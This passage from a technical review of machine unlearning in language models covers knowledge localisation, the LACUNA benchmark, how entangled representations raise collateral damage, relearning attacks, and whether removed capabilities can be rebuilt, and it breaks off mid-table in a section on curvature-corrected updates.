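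Third, an attribution score describes one behaviour at the model's current weights. It may miss other behaviours that use the same weights, and it may become outdated as training changes them. *The Anatomy of an Edit* compares successful and failed edits after they are made, and finds that attention in the middle and late layers contributes most to promoting the new answer. Scores computed for the old answer before the edit might not identify those parts.

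How much this ageing matters seems to depend on the type of knowledge. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that factual knowledge relies mainly on MLPs, whose role changes little during further training, so old scores stay fairly accurate. Its supporting experiment compared unlearning the WMDP biology questions with unlearning the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. The paper uses this stability to explain why many studies report that localised unlearning far outperforms unlearning at randomly chosen locations. Lee and colleagues did not find that pattern under their own evaluation.

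Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested both the storage assumption and the ageing of scores. They inserted synthetic facts through known sets of weights, then computed a score to locate them. The score ranked a true storage location above a false one about 98% of the time, but the storage location matched the better place for unlearning in only 17 of 36 cases, about the rate expected by chance. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, gave the better result in 35 of the 36. The kind of update mattered far more than where the fact was stored, much as the choice of layer had mattered more than the tracing effect in the editing experiments.

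The best place to update also depended on the unlearning objective. Qian and colleagues selected equal numbers of weight groups for NPO and SimNPO, and only about a quarter of the groups selected for one were also selected for the other. An attribution method based only on the stored fact would select the same groups for both objectives.

To test whether the selection becomes outdated during training, they paused partway through and allowed a method to replace up to 10% of the selected groups. With gradient difference, this improved the final result in six of twelve comparisons and made no difference in the rest. The average gain was 0.165 on their scale, but the median was only 0.0025, so a few cases account for most of the benefit. No comparison got worse, but this is not very informative because the method could always keep its original selection.

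Their alternative to storage scores is to predict what the unlearning update would do. For each group of weights, they use the first-order rule to estimate how much the update would help forgetting, then subtract the predicted damage to retained behaviour. They also rank groups lower if updating them would change unrelated behaviour. On a version of TOFU, this score, combined with the option to reselect during training, beat existing selection methods in 19 of 20 comparisons, although several margins were close to zero.

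## LACUNA: unlearning tested where the storage weights are known

Comparing two attribution methods can't show whether either one finds the right weights, because two methods that agree may both be wrong, and a disagreement doesn't show which one is. According to *LACUNA*, Chang and colleagues found a further problem with these methods, which is that they select largely the same neurons for different memorised passages.

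Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (July 2026) avoid the circularity by choosing the storage weights before training the model on the data. Lee and colleagues had done something similar with value vectors. LACUNA works with individual weights and uses a much longer training run. Unlike the earlier experiment, it also measures which weights an unlearning method changes and whether the forgotten details return after further training.

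### How the profiles get into chosen weights

The personal details come from a collection of profiles of invented people, each written in several styles, such as encyclopedia-like articles, forum discussions and marketplace listings. Boglioni and colleagues picked 1,200 of these profiles and divided them into six groups. They then continued training two open OLMo models, one with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion. The training data contained 1.4 billion tokens of profile text, 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about the same people, and 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text.

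Each group is assigned a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. The eligible weights exclude those in the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. When the model trains on text about a person, gradient masking allows changes only to the 5% assigned to that person's group. Ordinary text updates all the weights, so the weights that store profiles are also trained on general language.

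The forget set and the retain set each contain three groups, with 5% of the eligible weights per group. The details to forget therefore sit in 15% of the eligible weights, and the details to keep in a different 15%. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough of the profiles to be useful. Even at 5%, the models memorised less than they did when training could change every weight. General ability stayed close to that of the original models.

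The tests cover email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For each kind of detail, the researchers kept 100 forget profiles and 100 retain profiles that the model had demonstrably memorised. They always paired a forget set for one kind of detail with a retain set for another, so a model that has to forget some people's email addresses never has to keep other people's at the same time. They did this because some methods forgot poorly when both sets covered the same kind of detail. The pairing also makes the test easier, because a model could pass by getting every email address wrong, including those of people it was never asked to forget.

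### Measuring localisation precision

Localisation precision is the extent to which unlearning changes the weights that store the forgotten details. Boglioni and colleagues measure it with a standard statistic, ROC AUC. They give every weight a score, such as how much it changed during unlearning. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, with ties counting as half.

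Suppose two storage weights change by 0.9 and 0.3, and three non-storage weights change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Pairing each storage weight with each non-storage weight gives six pairs. The storage weight changed more in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1.0 means every storage weight changed more than every non-storage weight, and 0.5 means the size of the change does not separate the two kinds. Because the AUC compares pairs, the small share of storage weights in the model does not distort it.

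Besides the size of a weight's change, other scores measure whether unlearning reversed the change made to the weight when the model learned the profiles, or how much more the weight changed than in a control model that never stored profiles in those weights. A simple classifier also combines the scores. LACUNA reports each method's highest AUC across these options, so a low result is unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of score.

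Localisation precision measures where a method acted, so a high AUC does not mean that the knowledge is gone. Replacing all the storage weights with large random numbers, for example, would give a score close to 1.0 but ruin the model. The other tests have to measure what the method achieved. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", reserves that term for methods that aim for the retrained model, and excludes those that only make certain outputs less likely or make the model's answers uninformative.

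### The methods and their effect on answers

The comparison includes three existing methods. Boglioni and colleagues chose SimNPO as the leading gradient-based method based on *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a project that tests unlearning methods and metrics in one framework. The other two methods try to locate the knowledge before removing it.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds on the editing methods ROME and MEMIT. Like them, it changes the output matrices of selected MLPs, but it removes from each change the part that would alter the layer's output on a sample of facts to keep. It was designed to replace outdated facts, and in the paper's own tests it preserved general ability through 2,000 successive edits. For the new test, the researchers applied AlphaEdit to layers 4 to 8 of both models without tracing the profiles, relying on earlier findings that early-to-middle layers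 work well.

The original MemFlex compares forget and retain gradients for whole modules instead of value vectors, then trains only the modules it selects. Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) designed it in *To Forget or Not?* for cases where a model should forget some facts about a person and keep others, such as forgetting where J.K. Rowling lives but still being able to name her best-known work. In their tests on private details, MemFlex best balanced forgetting and retention, although its forgetting was only modest.

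OracleGrad applies gradient difference, one of the simplest unlearning objectives, but changes only the weights that store the forget set. It is a reference method that no developer could use on an ordinary model, where those weights are unknown. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-weight model. Forget and retain accuracy are the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the correct preceding tokens.

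| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Probability of retained answers | Change in MMLU, points | Localisation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 4.5% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 1.7% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

AlphaEdit damaged the details to keep about as much as the details to forget, and more aggressive settings damaged both further. This happened even with the smaller model, for which the sample of facts to keep included the retain set. Boglioni and colleagues attribute the similar damage to the shared question format, which gives forget and retain prompts overlapping activations. General ability barely changed, so AlphaEdit protected encyclopedic knowledge much better than it protected the other profiles.

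MemFlex looks better on retained details only when judged by accuracy. The right token usually remained the model's first choice, but the probability of the answer fell almost to zero. In the larger model, MemFlex unlearned email addresses as thoroughly as OracleGrad and kept retain accuracy at 100%, but the probability of the retained answers fell to 0.0%.

SimNPO kept the retained details intact but reduced the model's general ability. Accuracy on MMLU fell only slightly in the table, but on ARC, a set of school science questions, it fell by 18 points on the easier half and 12 on the harder half. OracleGrad gained 2 points on the easier half and lost 2 on the harder half. All the reported changes on ARC are multiples of two points, which suggests that each test used only about 50 questions, so a difference of a few points means little. The larger model gives firmer evidence. SimNPO lost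 between 25 and 31 points on MMLU there, depending on the kind of detail, while OracleGrad never lost more than 1.5.

Email addresses are also the most favourable case for OracleGrad. In the smaller model, SimNPO's forget accuracy was 0.9% for driver's licences and 6.8% for birth cities, against 0.1% and 0.0% for OracleGrad. SimNPO removed phone numbers more thoroughly than OracleGrad, with forget accuracy of 1.7% against 6.3% in the smaller model and 1.1% against 11.0% in the larger one.

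### Why the existing methods miss the storage weights

A gradient does not show how a weight reached its current value. SimNPO's precision stayed between 0.512 and 0.516 for every kind of detail in both models, and AlphaEdit's and MemFlex's never rose above 0.501.

Suppose a layer computes a score by multiplying each of two activations by its own weight and adding the results. When the model learned a phone number, a mask allowed only the first weight to change, and training raised that weight by 1. On the prompt a developer uses for unlearning, both activations equal 1. The gradient is therefore the same for both weights, and an unlearning run that lowers the score by 1 subtracts 0.5 from each. The model now gives the intended score on that prompt, but half of the original change remains in the first weight.

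The difference appears on other prompts. When a prompt activates only the first neuron, the score is still 0.5 higher than before the model learned the number. When a prompt activates only the second, the score is 0.5 lower than it should be, which may damage something unrelated. Lowering the first weight by 1 would give the right score on all three prompts. This is a good reason to expect that changing the storage weights could matter outside the forget set, even when it makes no difference within it.

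SimNPO's small excess over 0.5 probably doesn't reflect any ability to find the forget set. Its precision for email addresses in the smaller model rose from 0.515 to 0.519 when the researchers also counted the weights that store retained profiles as correct. If SimNPO changed both kinds of storage weight equally, and a weight of either kind scored higher than an ordinary weight 51.9% of the time, its precision on the forget weights alone would be about 0.516, because the comparison would include some retain weights that it had changed just as much. This is close to the reported 0.515.

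The design also prevents methods that work by choosing layers or modules from scoring well, because the storage weights are scattered at random and every weight matrix contains about the same share of them. MemFlex can score above 0.5 only if it also changes the right individual weights within its chosen modules. Boglioni and colleagues checked its precision inside those modules and found no improvement. They had also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised the profiles about equally well. They chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about a model's architecture. A test with whole units would have been fairer to MemFlex and AlphaEdit, since knowledge in ordinary models may well cluster in certain neurons or layers.

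OracleGrad can change only storage weights, but it still scores below 1.0, possibly because some of those weights never changed. If no weight outside the mask changes, scoring weights by how much they changed gives an AUC of 0.915 when about 83% of the storage weights have changed.

### What came back after further training

To see whether the details were still in the model, Boglioni and colleagues trained the last two layers again on questions and answers about other people, whose details the model had also memorised but who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The researchers then prompted the model for the forgotten details and counted how many of the 100 forget profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. The extra training contained none of the forgotten answers, so a correct answer afterwards was either still recoverable from the weights or a lucky guess.

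The attack recovered large parts of the forget set from models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex. AlphaEdit's result is weak evidence about durability, because the smaller model still got 63% of the email tokens right before the attack. Some addresses also came back after SimNPO, but fewer. OracleGrad leaked the fewest, and the researchers take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases knowledge, while imprecise unlearning only hides it.

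For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant, even though SimNPO's precision was about 0.52 and OracleGrad's about 0.91, a gap as large as the one for email addresses. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, with a precision of 0.500. The researchers mention both results but treat the second as an isolated exception. Together, the results show that a method can resist this attack without specifically targeting the storage weights.

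Email addresses are also easier to guess than licence numbers, because they often contain the person's name. A model that had never seen a profile might sometimes produce the right address in 200 attempts. Running the same attack on such a model would show how many of the apparent leaks are guesses.

The profiles that leaked after SimNPO were largely the same ones that leaked after OracleGrad, and for driver's licences the two sets matched exactly. The numbers are small, but the overlap suggests that some details are hard to remove whichever weights a method changes. The larger model leaked less overall, but Boglioni and colleagues are unsure whether it forgets better or their simple attack is too weak for a model of that size.

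### Does knowing the storage weights explain OracleGrad's success?

OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective and training settings as well as in the weights it is allowed to change. In the larger model, for example, SimNPO's learning rate was twice OracleGrad's, which may account for some of SimNPO's drop on MMLU. No run applied gradient difference to a random 15% of the weights, so OracleGrad's advantage could come from its objective, its settings or changing fewer weights, and knowing which weights store the concept might contribute little.

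The attack may also favour OracleGrad. It retrains only the last two layers, which OracleGrad could not have changed because they hold no profile weights. SimNPO could change those layers, and if it achieved part of its forgetting by blocking answers there, the attack would undo that part directly. OracleGrad's changes all lie in earlier layers, which the attack leaves alone. Unlearning restricted to a random selection of weights in those earlier layers might therefore resist the attack just as well.

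LACUNA also separates the forget set from the retain set during training. The retain loss can still depend on the forget weights, because every weight takes part in the computation. But the retained profiles never changed those weights during training, so undoing the changes made by the forget profiles preserves what the model learned about the other people. Few concepts that a developer would want to remove are likely to be so separate from related concepts. If the same weights stored both virology and vaccine design, a perfect map of where virology is stored would also cover much of what the model needs for vaccines.

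Boglioni and colleagues concede that it may not always be realistic to localise knowledge, and that ordinary models may not store memories in very localised places. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what a model memorises to chosen weights during training, as gradient routing does. Their results support this approach better than they support searching a finished model for storage weights. OracleGrad works because the researchers saved the masks used in training. When they trained a classifier to recover the masks from the finished model, it barely beat random guessing.

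### Comparison with the results of Lee and colleagues

The test appears to contradict a controlled experiment by Lee and colleagues, which also used known storage locations but found no significant benefit from updating the exact value vectors that stored the forget set. Boglioni and colleagues cite that work as evidence that success does not depend on the weights that existing attribution methods select, but this describes only the first half of the work, and the controlled experiment is in the second.

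Lee and colleagues varied only the location of the trainable weights, holding their number and the objective constant, so their result is better evidence than the newer study's on whether location improves the trade-off between forgetting and retention. They also repeated each comparison with five random seeds, whereas the newer study reports a single figure for each setting. Their use of whole value vectors doesn't seem to explain why the results differ, because WAGLE again did no better than a random selection when they tried it on single weights.

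The two studies also built their models differently. Lee and colleagues trained their storage vectors on the retained authors before training them on the authors to be forgotten, so restricting unlearning to those vectors offered no special protection. In the newer test, the storage weights for the forget set were not trained on the retained profiles. Knowing where the information is stored may help when the weights are separate and make little difference when they are shared. This would reconcile the two results, and would make Lee and colleagues' result the better guide to ordinary models.

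The newer test adds most on durability, because Lee and colleagues measured only what the model could still produce straight after unlearning. The relearning test of Guo and colleagues showed that edits that look equally successful at that point can differ in how much knowledge returns. So the storage weights may matter for lasting erasure even if they do not matter for the immediate trade-off. The email results suggest this, but the results for phone and licence numbers do not.

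One more experiment could settle much of this. It would run gradient difference on the models of Boglioni and colleagues with OracleGrad's settings, but update only a random 15% of the eligible weights that store none of the profiles. If email addresses then resurfaced more often than they do after OracleGrad, the likely reason would be which weights were changed. If they did not, the conclusion of Lee and colleagues would apply to resistance against this attack as well as to immediate outputs.

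## Biology in Wikipedia models: what shared representations cost

LACUNA and the experiment of Lee and colleagues may have given different results because their models differed in how separately they stored forgotten and retained knowledge, but neither study varied this separation. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to varying it in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models on the same text, separating knowledge of biology from other knowledge to different degrees, and applied the same unlearning methods to all six.

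Many researchers had suspected that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging, but Wybitul and colleagues argue that the evidence was indirect. Earlier studies kept the model fixed and changed either the data or the unlearning method. If a forget set that resembles the retain set is harder to remove, the cause could be how the model represents the two sets or the similarity of the texts themselves. Changing only the model makes it possible to separate these explanations.

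### Six models trained on the same articles

Each model has 254 million weights and learned from English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. The researchers used Wikipedia's own topic labels to divide the articles into three groups:

- The forget set contains all biology articles, about 3.7% of the tokens.
- The adjacent set covers medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.
- The retain set contains everything else, including culture, geography, history and the other sciences.

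Wybitul and colleagues used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to separate biology from the model's other knowledge. This training method lets biology articles change only a small set of reserved weights. In each layer, these belong to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units. SGTM's inventors intended developers to delete the reserved weights after training, but Wybitul and colleagues kept them because they wanted to control how separate biology was and then remove it by other means.

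The six models differ in the share of training steps that used SGTM: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The ordinary training steps came first. Mixing ordinary and SGTM steps throughout would have separated biology strongly even at a low SGTM share, because weights that begin to specialise in a topic tend to absorb more of it, including from unlabelled text.

These percentages overstate how much SGTM the lower settings received. The learning rate declines along a cosine curve, so later steps are smaller. If the rate ends near zero, the last 20% of steps account for less than 2% of the sum of the learning rates, the last 40% for roughly a tenth, and the last 60% for roughly a third.

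### Measuring how separate two subjects are

To compare two groups of articles, the researchers sampled 1,024 test passages, averaged each passage's final-layer activations and scaled the result to length 1. Each passage then becomes a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. They applied three measures to the two clouds of points:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds. A lower score means the subjects are more separate.
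- Maximum mean discrepancy transforms the points and then measures the distance between the two averages. Because of the transformation, clouds with the same centre but different shapes still count as different.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto a line and finds how far the points of one would have to move to match the other. It averages the squared distance over 512 random lines. If two biology passages fall at 0.1 and 0.3 on a line and two history passages at 0.7 and 0.9, each point has to move 0.6, which gives 0.36 for that line.

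On all three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps rose. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so biology is less separated in three of the six models and more separated in the other three. The small learning rate late in training may partly explain why the 20% and 40% models changed so little.

The distance between the retain and adjacent sets served as a control. SGTM treats both sets identically, so the distance should have stayed about the same. It grew, but only a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and the retain set. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that medicine and chemistry articles contain unlabeled biology, and that SGTM therefore changed how the models represent those articles too. Consistent with this, biology separated from the adjacent set only about two-thirds as much as from the retain set.

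All three measures use the same final-layer points, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent tests would be. They also provide little evidence about the earlier layers, because two subjects can be far apart at the final layer even after passing through many of the same weights.

### What it costs to forget biology

Wybitul and colleagues unlearned biology with RMU and two other methods, none of which used any information about how the models had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which comes from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, is a form of gradient difference. It minimises

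$$L_{\text{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[-\log p] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[-p^{\alpha}\log p]$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct token and both averages run over tokens. The factor $p^\alpha$ gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently, so the push weakens once a token has become unlikely. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value in this experiment, the effect is mild. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.01 still gets 0.63.

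Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the retain set and rewards the model for moving away from its original weights $\theta_0$:

$$L_{\text{WDR}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[-\log p] - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of weights. If every weight moves by 0.01, the square root equals 0.01. With $\lambda = 30$, the reward is 0.3, which can offset an equal rise in the retain loss. The objective includes no biology text. The retain term protects only what the retained articles require, so any other knowledge may decay as the weights drift.

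The six models had different losses before unlearning, so the researchers measured how far each loss rose from its starting point. They tried four to six settings per method, ran each with five random seeds, and plotted the best trade-offs between forgetting and retention. They stopped a run once its biology loss slightly exceeded that of a model trained without the biology articles, because they reasoned that any further increase would reflect general damage rather than the removal of biology.

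The table below compares the most separated models with the model that had no SGTM steps, at a rise of 0.4 in the forget loss. At that rise, the geometric mean probability of the correct token in a biology article falls by a third, since $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$.

| Method | Retain cost | Loss on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |
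| WDR | About 1.3 times lower | Lower on average, but errors overlap |

The result is clearest with WGA. The model without SGTM had the highest retain cost at every level of forgetting, and the results fall into the same two clusters as the measures of separation. With WDR, the average retain costs differ in the same direction, but the standard errors overlap, so these results would not be convincing alone. WDR never uses the biology gradient, which might explain the weaker effect, but the experiment doesn't test this.

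The fourfold difference under RMU is a ratio between very small numbers. RMU's retain costs were about a hundred times smaller than WDR's, so the choice of method mattered far more here than the structure of the model. A low retain cost does not make RMU the better method, because RMU mainly suppresses knowledge, and Wybitul and colleagues did not test relearning. The 20% model is an exception. It did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, although its representations place it in the other cluster and it had received very little SGTM. Something other than entanglement, possibly chance, must be affecting retain costs this small.

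The five seeds repeat the unlearning but not the original training, so the error ranges do not measure how much two models trained the same way would differ. With one model at each setting, the evidence is only a comparison between two groups of three small models.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may also change more than entanglement. It confines what the model learns from biology articles to about 3% of the attention heads and 1.6% of the MLP units, so the knowledge becomes more concentrated as well as more separate. That could make it easier to remove, even with an unlearning method that isn't given its location. The models also started from different losses, so a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of lost biology in each. But the articles and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so neither can explain the differences in collateral damage. The result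 also fits the idea that LACUNA's reference method benefited from a separation that ordinary models lack.

### Why medicine and chemistry suffer more

Unlearning damaged the adjacent subjects more than the retained ones. Medicine and chemistry depend on many of the same concepts as biology, so their gradients probably point in a similar direction to the forget gradient. The adjacent subjects also had no protection, because none of the three methods trained on their articles.

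The toy model with two weights shows how these causes combine. Its forget gradient was $(2, 1)$, its retain gradient was $(1, 2)$, and gradient difference moved the weights along $(1, -1)$. Suppose medicine has the gradient $(1.5, 1)$. With a step size of 0.1, the forget loss rises by 0.1. The retain term makes the retain loss, which covers history and geography, fall by 0.1, but the loss on medicine still rises by $0.1 \times (1.5 - 1) = 0.05$.

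Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, trace this kind of damage to the activations and gradients used to compute an update. These are mostly general rather than specific to the fact being removed, so the update also affects other facts that use the same general representations. Sondej and Yang expect unlearning biohazardous facts to disrupt many harmless biological concepts in this way. Further training on unrelated biology text may repair these shared concepts, which could explain why it sometimes brings back the facts a model was supposed to forget.

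In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how far the damage spreads in larger models. They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found the Wikipedia articles closest to each topic, and generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions from those articles. For influenza B, the closest articles cover other influenza viruses, those on herd immunity and DNA sequencing are further away, and the most distant are unrelated. They then tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights.

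For every method, accuracy fell most near the unlearned topic and less at greater distances. But gradient difference caused steep losses at all distances, while Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) did less damage as the distance grew. A single score on a broad test such as MMLU hides this pattern, because most of its questions are far from the forget set.

Rinberg and colleagues also found that ELM's curve was nearly identical on four base models, and they concluded that the spread of damage depends on the method, not the model. In the Wikipedia results, by contrast, the model made a large difference. This may be because the four base models had all gone through ordinary training, so biology may have been about equally entangled in each. The Wikipedia suite covers a much wider range of entanglement because the researchers created the separation deliberately. Both studies found that the choice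 of method has a large effect.

Adding medicine and chemistry text to the retain set could protect those subjects, but in the WMDP experiments, text this closely related to the unwanted knowledge tended to restore it. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) instead runs benign questions from the same field through the model and records the activations. It then computes the main directions in which those activations vary and treats them as representing the harmless ability to be protected. Protecting these directions also protects any harmful knowledge that lies along them, and the paper notes that hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary and reasoning pathways.

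### Facts that share a passage

The way the training text presents facts can also make them hard to separate. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned three open models on 862 facts about 100 invented people. In one version, each passage covered everything about one person, so a man's job, birthplace, wife and children might appear in two or three sentences. The researchers then tried to remove 100 random facts and keep the rest, so a passage usually contained both facts to remove and facts to keep.

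They scored each attempt on how quickly the model lost the two sets of facts. A score of 1 would mean that it forgot only the target facts, and 0.5 means that it lost both sets at the same rate. With gradient ascent, the scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.54, so unlearning was hardly selective. A second method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights, scored between 0.48 and 0.61.

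Wu and colleagues tested whether the shared passages were responsible. They removed all the facts about 12 people, so that each passage belonged entirely to one set. All 18 scores improved, by 0.02 to 0.13. They then returned to the original forget set but rewrote the passages as lists of single-fact sentences. All 12 comparisons improved, by 0.09 to 0.14.

The second test is more informative because the facts to forget and the facts to keep stayed the same. However, the rewritten passages also look more like the single sentences used for unlearning and testing, so some of the gain may come from the matching format. The researchers attribute the difficulty to entangled representations, but they changed the text and measured the answers without examining the representations directly. They also worked only with fine-tuned models, and their gradient ascent had no retain term, which might have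 protected the other facts.

If the effect also occurs in ordinary training, it would be a serious problem for unlearning hazardous knowledge. The same page of a textbook may explain how a pathogen spreads and how to treat the infection. Wu and colleagues suggest rewriting training data to separate likely targets from everything else, but developers would have to anticipate what someone will later want removed. Training on several paraphrases of each fact takes less effort and also helped. In 44 of 48 comparisons, models trained this way did as well as or better than models trained on a single wording.

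### Damage to subjects that seem unrelated

Features that overlap through superposition can have unrelated meanings, so unlearning could also damage knowledge unrelated to the forget set. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, looked for this effect in two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They measured how strongly the internal representations of different entities overlapped, then unlearned some entities and tested the models' knowledge of others outside the forget set.

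Another model graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When the unlearned entities overlapped strongly with the tested ones, the score for the tested entities fell by 0.331 on average, while the score for a separate group of general entities fell by 0.082. When the researchers unlearned the same number of randomly chosen entities, the score for the tested entities fell by only 0.052. Overlap predicted the damage much better than the number of entities unlearned did.

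The two requests were matched in the number of entities but not in how thoroughly the model forgot them, so stronger forgetting could account for part of the gap. The selection was based on overlap and did not exclude entities with related meanings, so it is unclear how much of the damage reached unrelated knowledge. Overlap also doesn't always cause damage. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) cites earlier work on small networks in which features share directions but the nonlinear steps that read them filter out the interference. Even so, a developer who tests only medicine and chemistry after unlearning biology might miss losses in subjects that seem much less related.

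### Can a model rebuild what it has forgotten?

Separating harmful from harmless knowledge more cleanly would not help if a model can rebuild the harmful capability from the harmless knowledge it keeps. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that this may happen. For example, after unlearning removes one way to synthesise a dangerous chemical, a model might still derive another from general chemistry. They therefore consider unlearning most promising for privacy, where the target is a specific set of records, and much less promising for controlling what a model can do.

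Suppose a dangerous procedure follows from two ordinary textbook facts. If a developer removes only the procedure, the model can derive it again. Removing one of the facts takes away legitimate knowledge, and weakening the model's ability to reason would damage almost everything it does. The developer could try to train the model to combine the two facts except in the dangerous context, but that would be closer to refusal than to forgetting, and unfamiliar wording might get around it.

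The argument is even stronger for skills. Someone who repairs a security flaw has to understand how an attacker could use it, so defence and attack involve much of the same work. Removing the underlying knowledge is also unattractive. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) considers removing all high-school chemistry to prevent dangerous inferences, and judges that this would likely be overbroad.

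With the same articles and the same method, the most separated Wikipedia models lost only about a quarter as much retained performance under WGA as the ordinary model did. Roughly three-quarters of the ordinary model's loss was therefore avoidable at that level of forgetting. The same was true of the adjacent subjects, which depend most on biology. These results count against the view that the subject matter makes collateral damage unavoidable, however the model is changed. That view follows from the strongest sceptical claim, which is that no method can remove dangerous capabilities and keep the benign ones, because the dangerous ones can be built from the benign ones.

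Rinberg and colleagues distinguish between unavoidable damage, which affects knowledge that could be used to rebuild the removed capability, and incidental damage, which can occur, for example, because two topics often appear together in the training data. The fourfold reduction suggests that much of the damage in ordinary models is incidental.

But the experiment did not try to separate harmful biology from harmless biology. Its forget set contained every biology article, so a model that forgot how vaccines work would have counted as a success. Loss on Wikipedia text is also a poor measure of capability, because a model can predict the wording of a medical article fairly well without being able to reason about the disease. Wybitul and colleagues did not test whether any of the models could work out missing biology from what remained, and models with 254 million weights would probably be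 too weak for such a test to mean much. The results therefore neither support nor weaken the claim that dangerous knowledge can be rebuilt.

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) come closer to testing the separation that developers want. They paired 2,583 harmful responses with benign ones about the same concepts, such as encryption or social engineering, fine-tuned models on both, and then tried to unlearn only the harmful half. Their main score is the helpfulness of a model's answers to benign questions minus the harmfulness of its answers to harmful ones. On Llama 3.1, the best unlearning method, RMU, reached 0.31, compared with 0.62 for a model fine-tuned only on the benign half.

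The higher score shows that a model can give useful answers about a concept without giving harmful ones. But the original Llama model already scored only 0.08 for harmfulness, whatever it had learned in its main training, so the result does not establish that the model lacks the harmful capability. Differences in style may also have made the two halves easier to tell apart, since an older model wrote the harmful responses and a newer one the benign ones. Kale and Harris also left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, where the sceptical argument matters most.

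The sceptics' argument also has a gap, because a model that can rebuild a capability in principle may not do so reliably. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step of a ten-step derivation right, independently of the others, it completes the derivation in about 35% of attempts. Some necessary facts, such as the result of a particular laboratory experiment, may be impossible to deduce. Removing stored knowledge could therefore make misuse slower and less dependable even when most of the capability's components remain.

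Knowledge of closely related topics seems to remain after current unlearning methods. Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about the closest neighbouring topics stayed well above accuracy on the WMDP questions, although the two sets may differ in difficulty. Any protection that depends on errors in reasoning also weakens as models improve. At 99% accuracy per step, a ten-step derivation succeeds about 90% of the time.

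## Gradient ascent compared with retraining

Wybitul and colleagues made unlearning less damaging by changing how a model stored biology. The damage also depends on the direction in which unlearning moves the weights. Gradient ascent follows the forget gradient uphill. Even with a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, where the retrained model can be calculated exactly, this direction usually doesn't lead to that model, because it doesn't account for the loss's curvature.

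### The exact correction

Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves. Moving a weight 0.1 away from its best value adds $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$ to the loss if the curvature is 100, but only 0.005 if the curvature is 1. For many weights, the curvatures form a square table called the Hessian, in which each entry is the rate at which the slope in one weight changes as another weight moves. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion entries.

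Let the retain loss be the sum over all the retained training examples, and let $H_r$ be its Hessian. The original training minimised the retain loss and the forget loss together. If it ran to completion, at weights $\theta^*$, the two gradients cancel there, so $g_r = -g_f$. Suppose the retain loss is quadratic, meaning that $H_r$ is the same everywhere. After a change $\delta$ in the weights, the gradient of the retain loss is

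$$g_r + H_r\delta = -g_f + H_r\delta$$

The retrained model minimises the retain loss alone, so this gradient must be zero there. Solving for $\delta$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{retrained}} = \theta^* + H_r^{-1} g_f$$

Gradient ascent instead moves to $\theta^* + \eta g_f$, which scales the gradient by the same $\eta$ in every direction. The exact correction uses the inverse Hessian, which divides the movement in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so it moves the parameters far in directions that the retained examples hardly constrain and very little in directions that they constrain tightly.

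In an example with two weights, $H_r = \text{diag}(100, 1)$, so the curvature is 100 in the first weight and 1 in the second, and $g_f = (1, 1)$. The exact correction is $(0.01, 1)$. The table shows how far the retain loss is above its minimum after each of several changes to the weights.

| Change in the weights | Retain loss |
|---|---|
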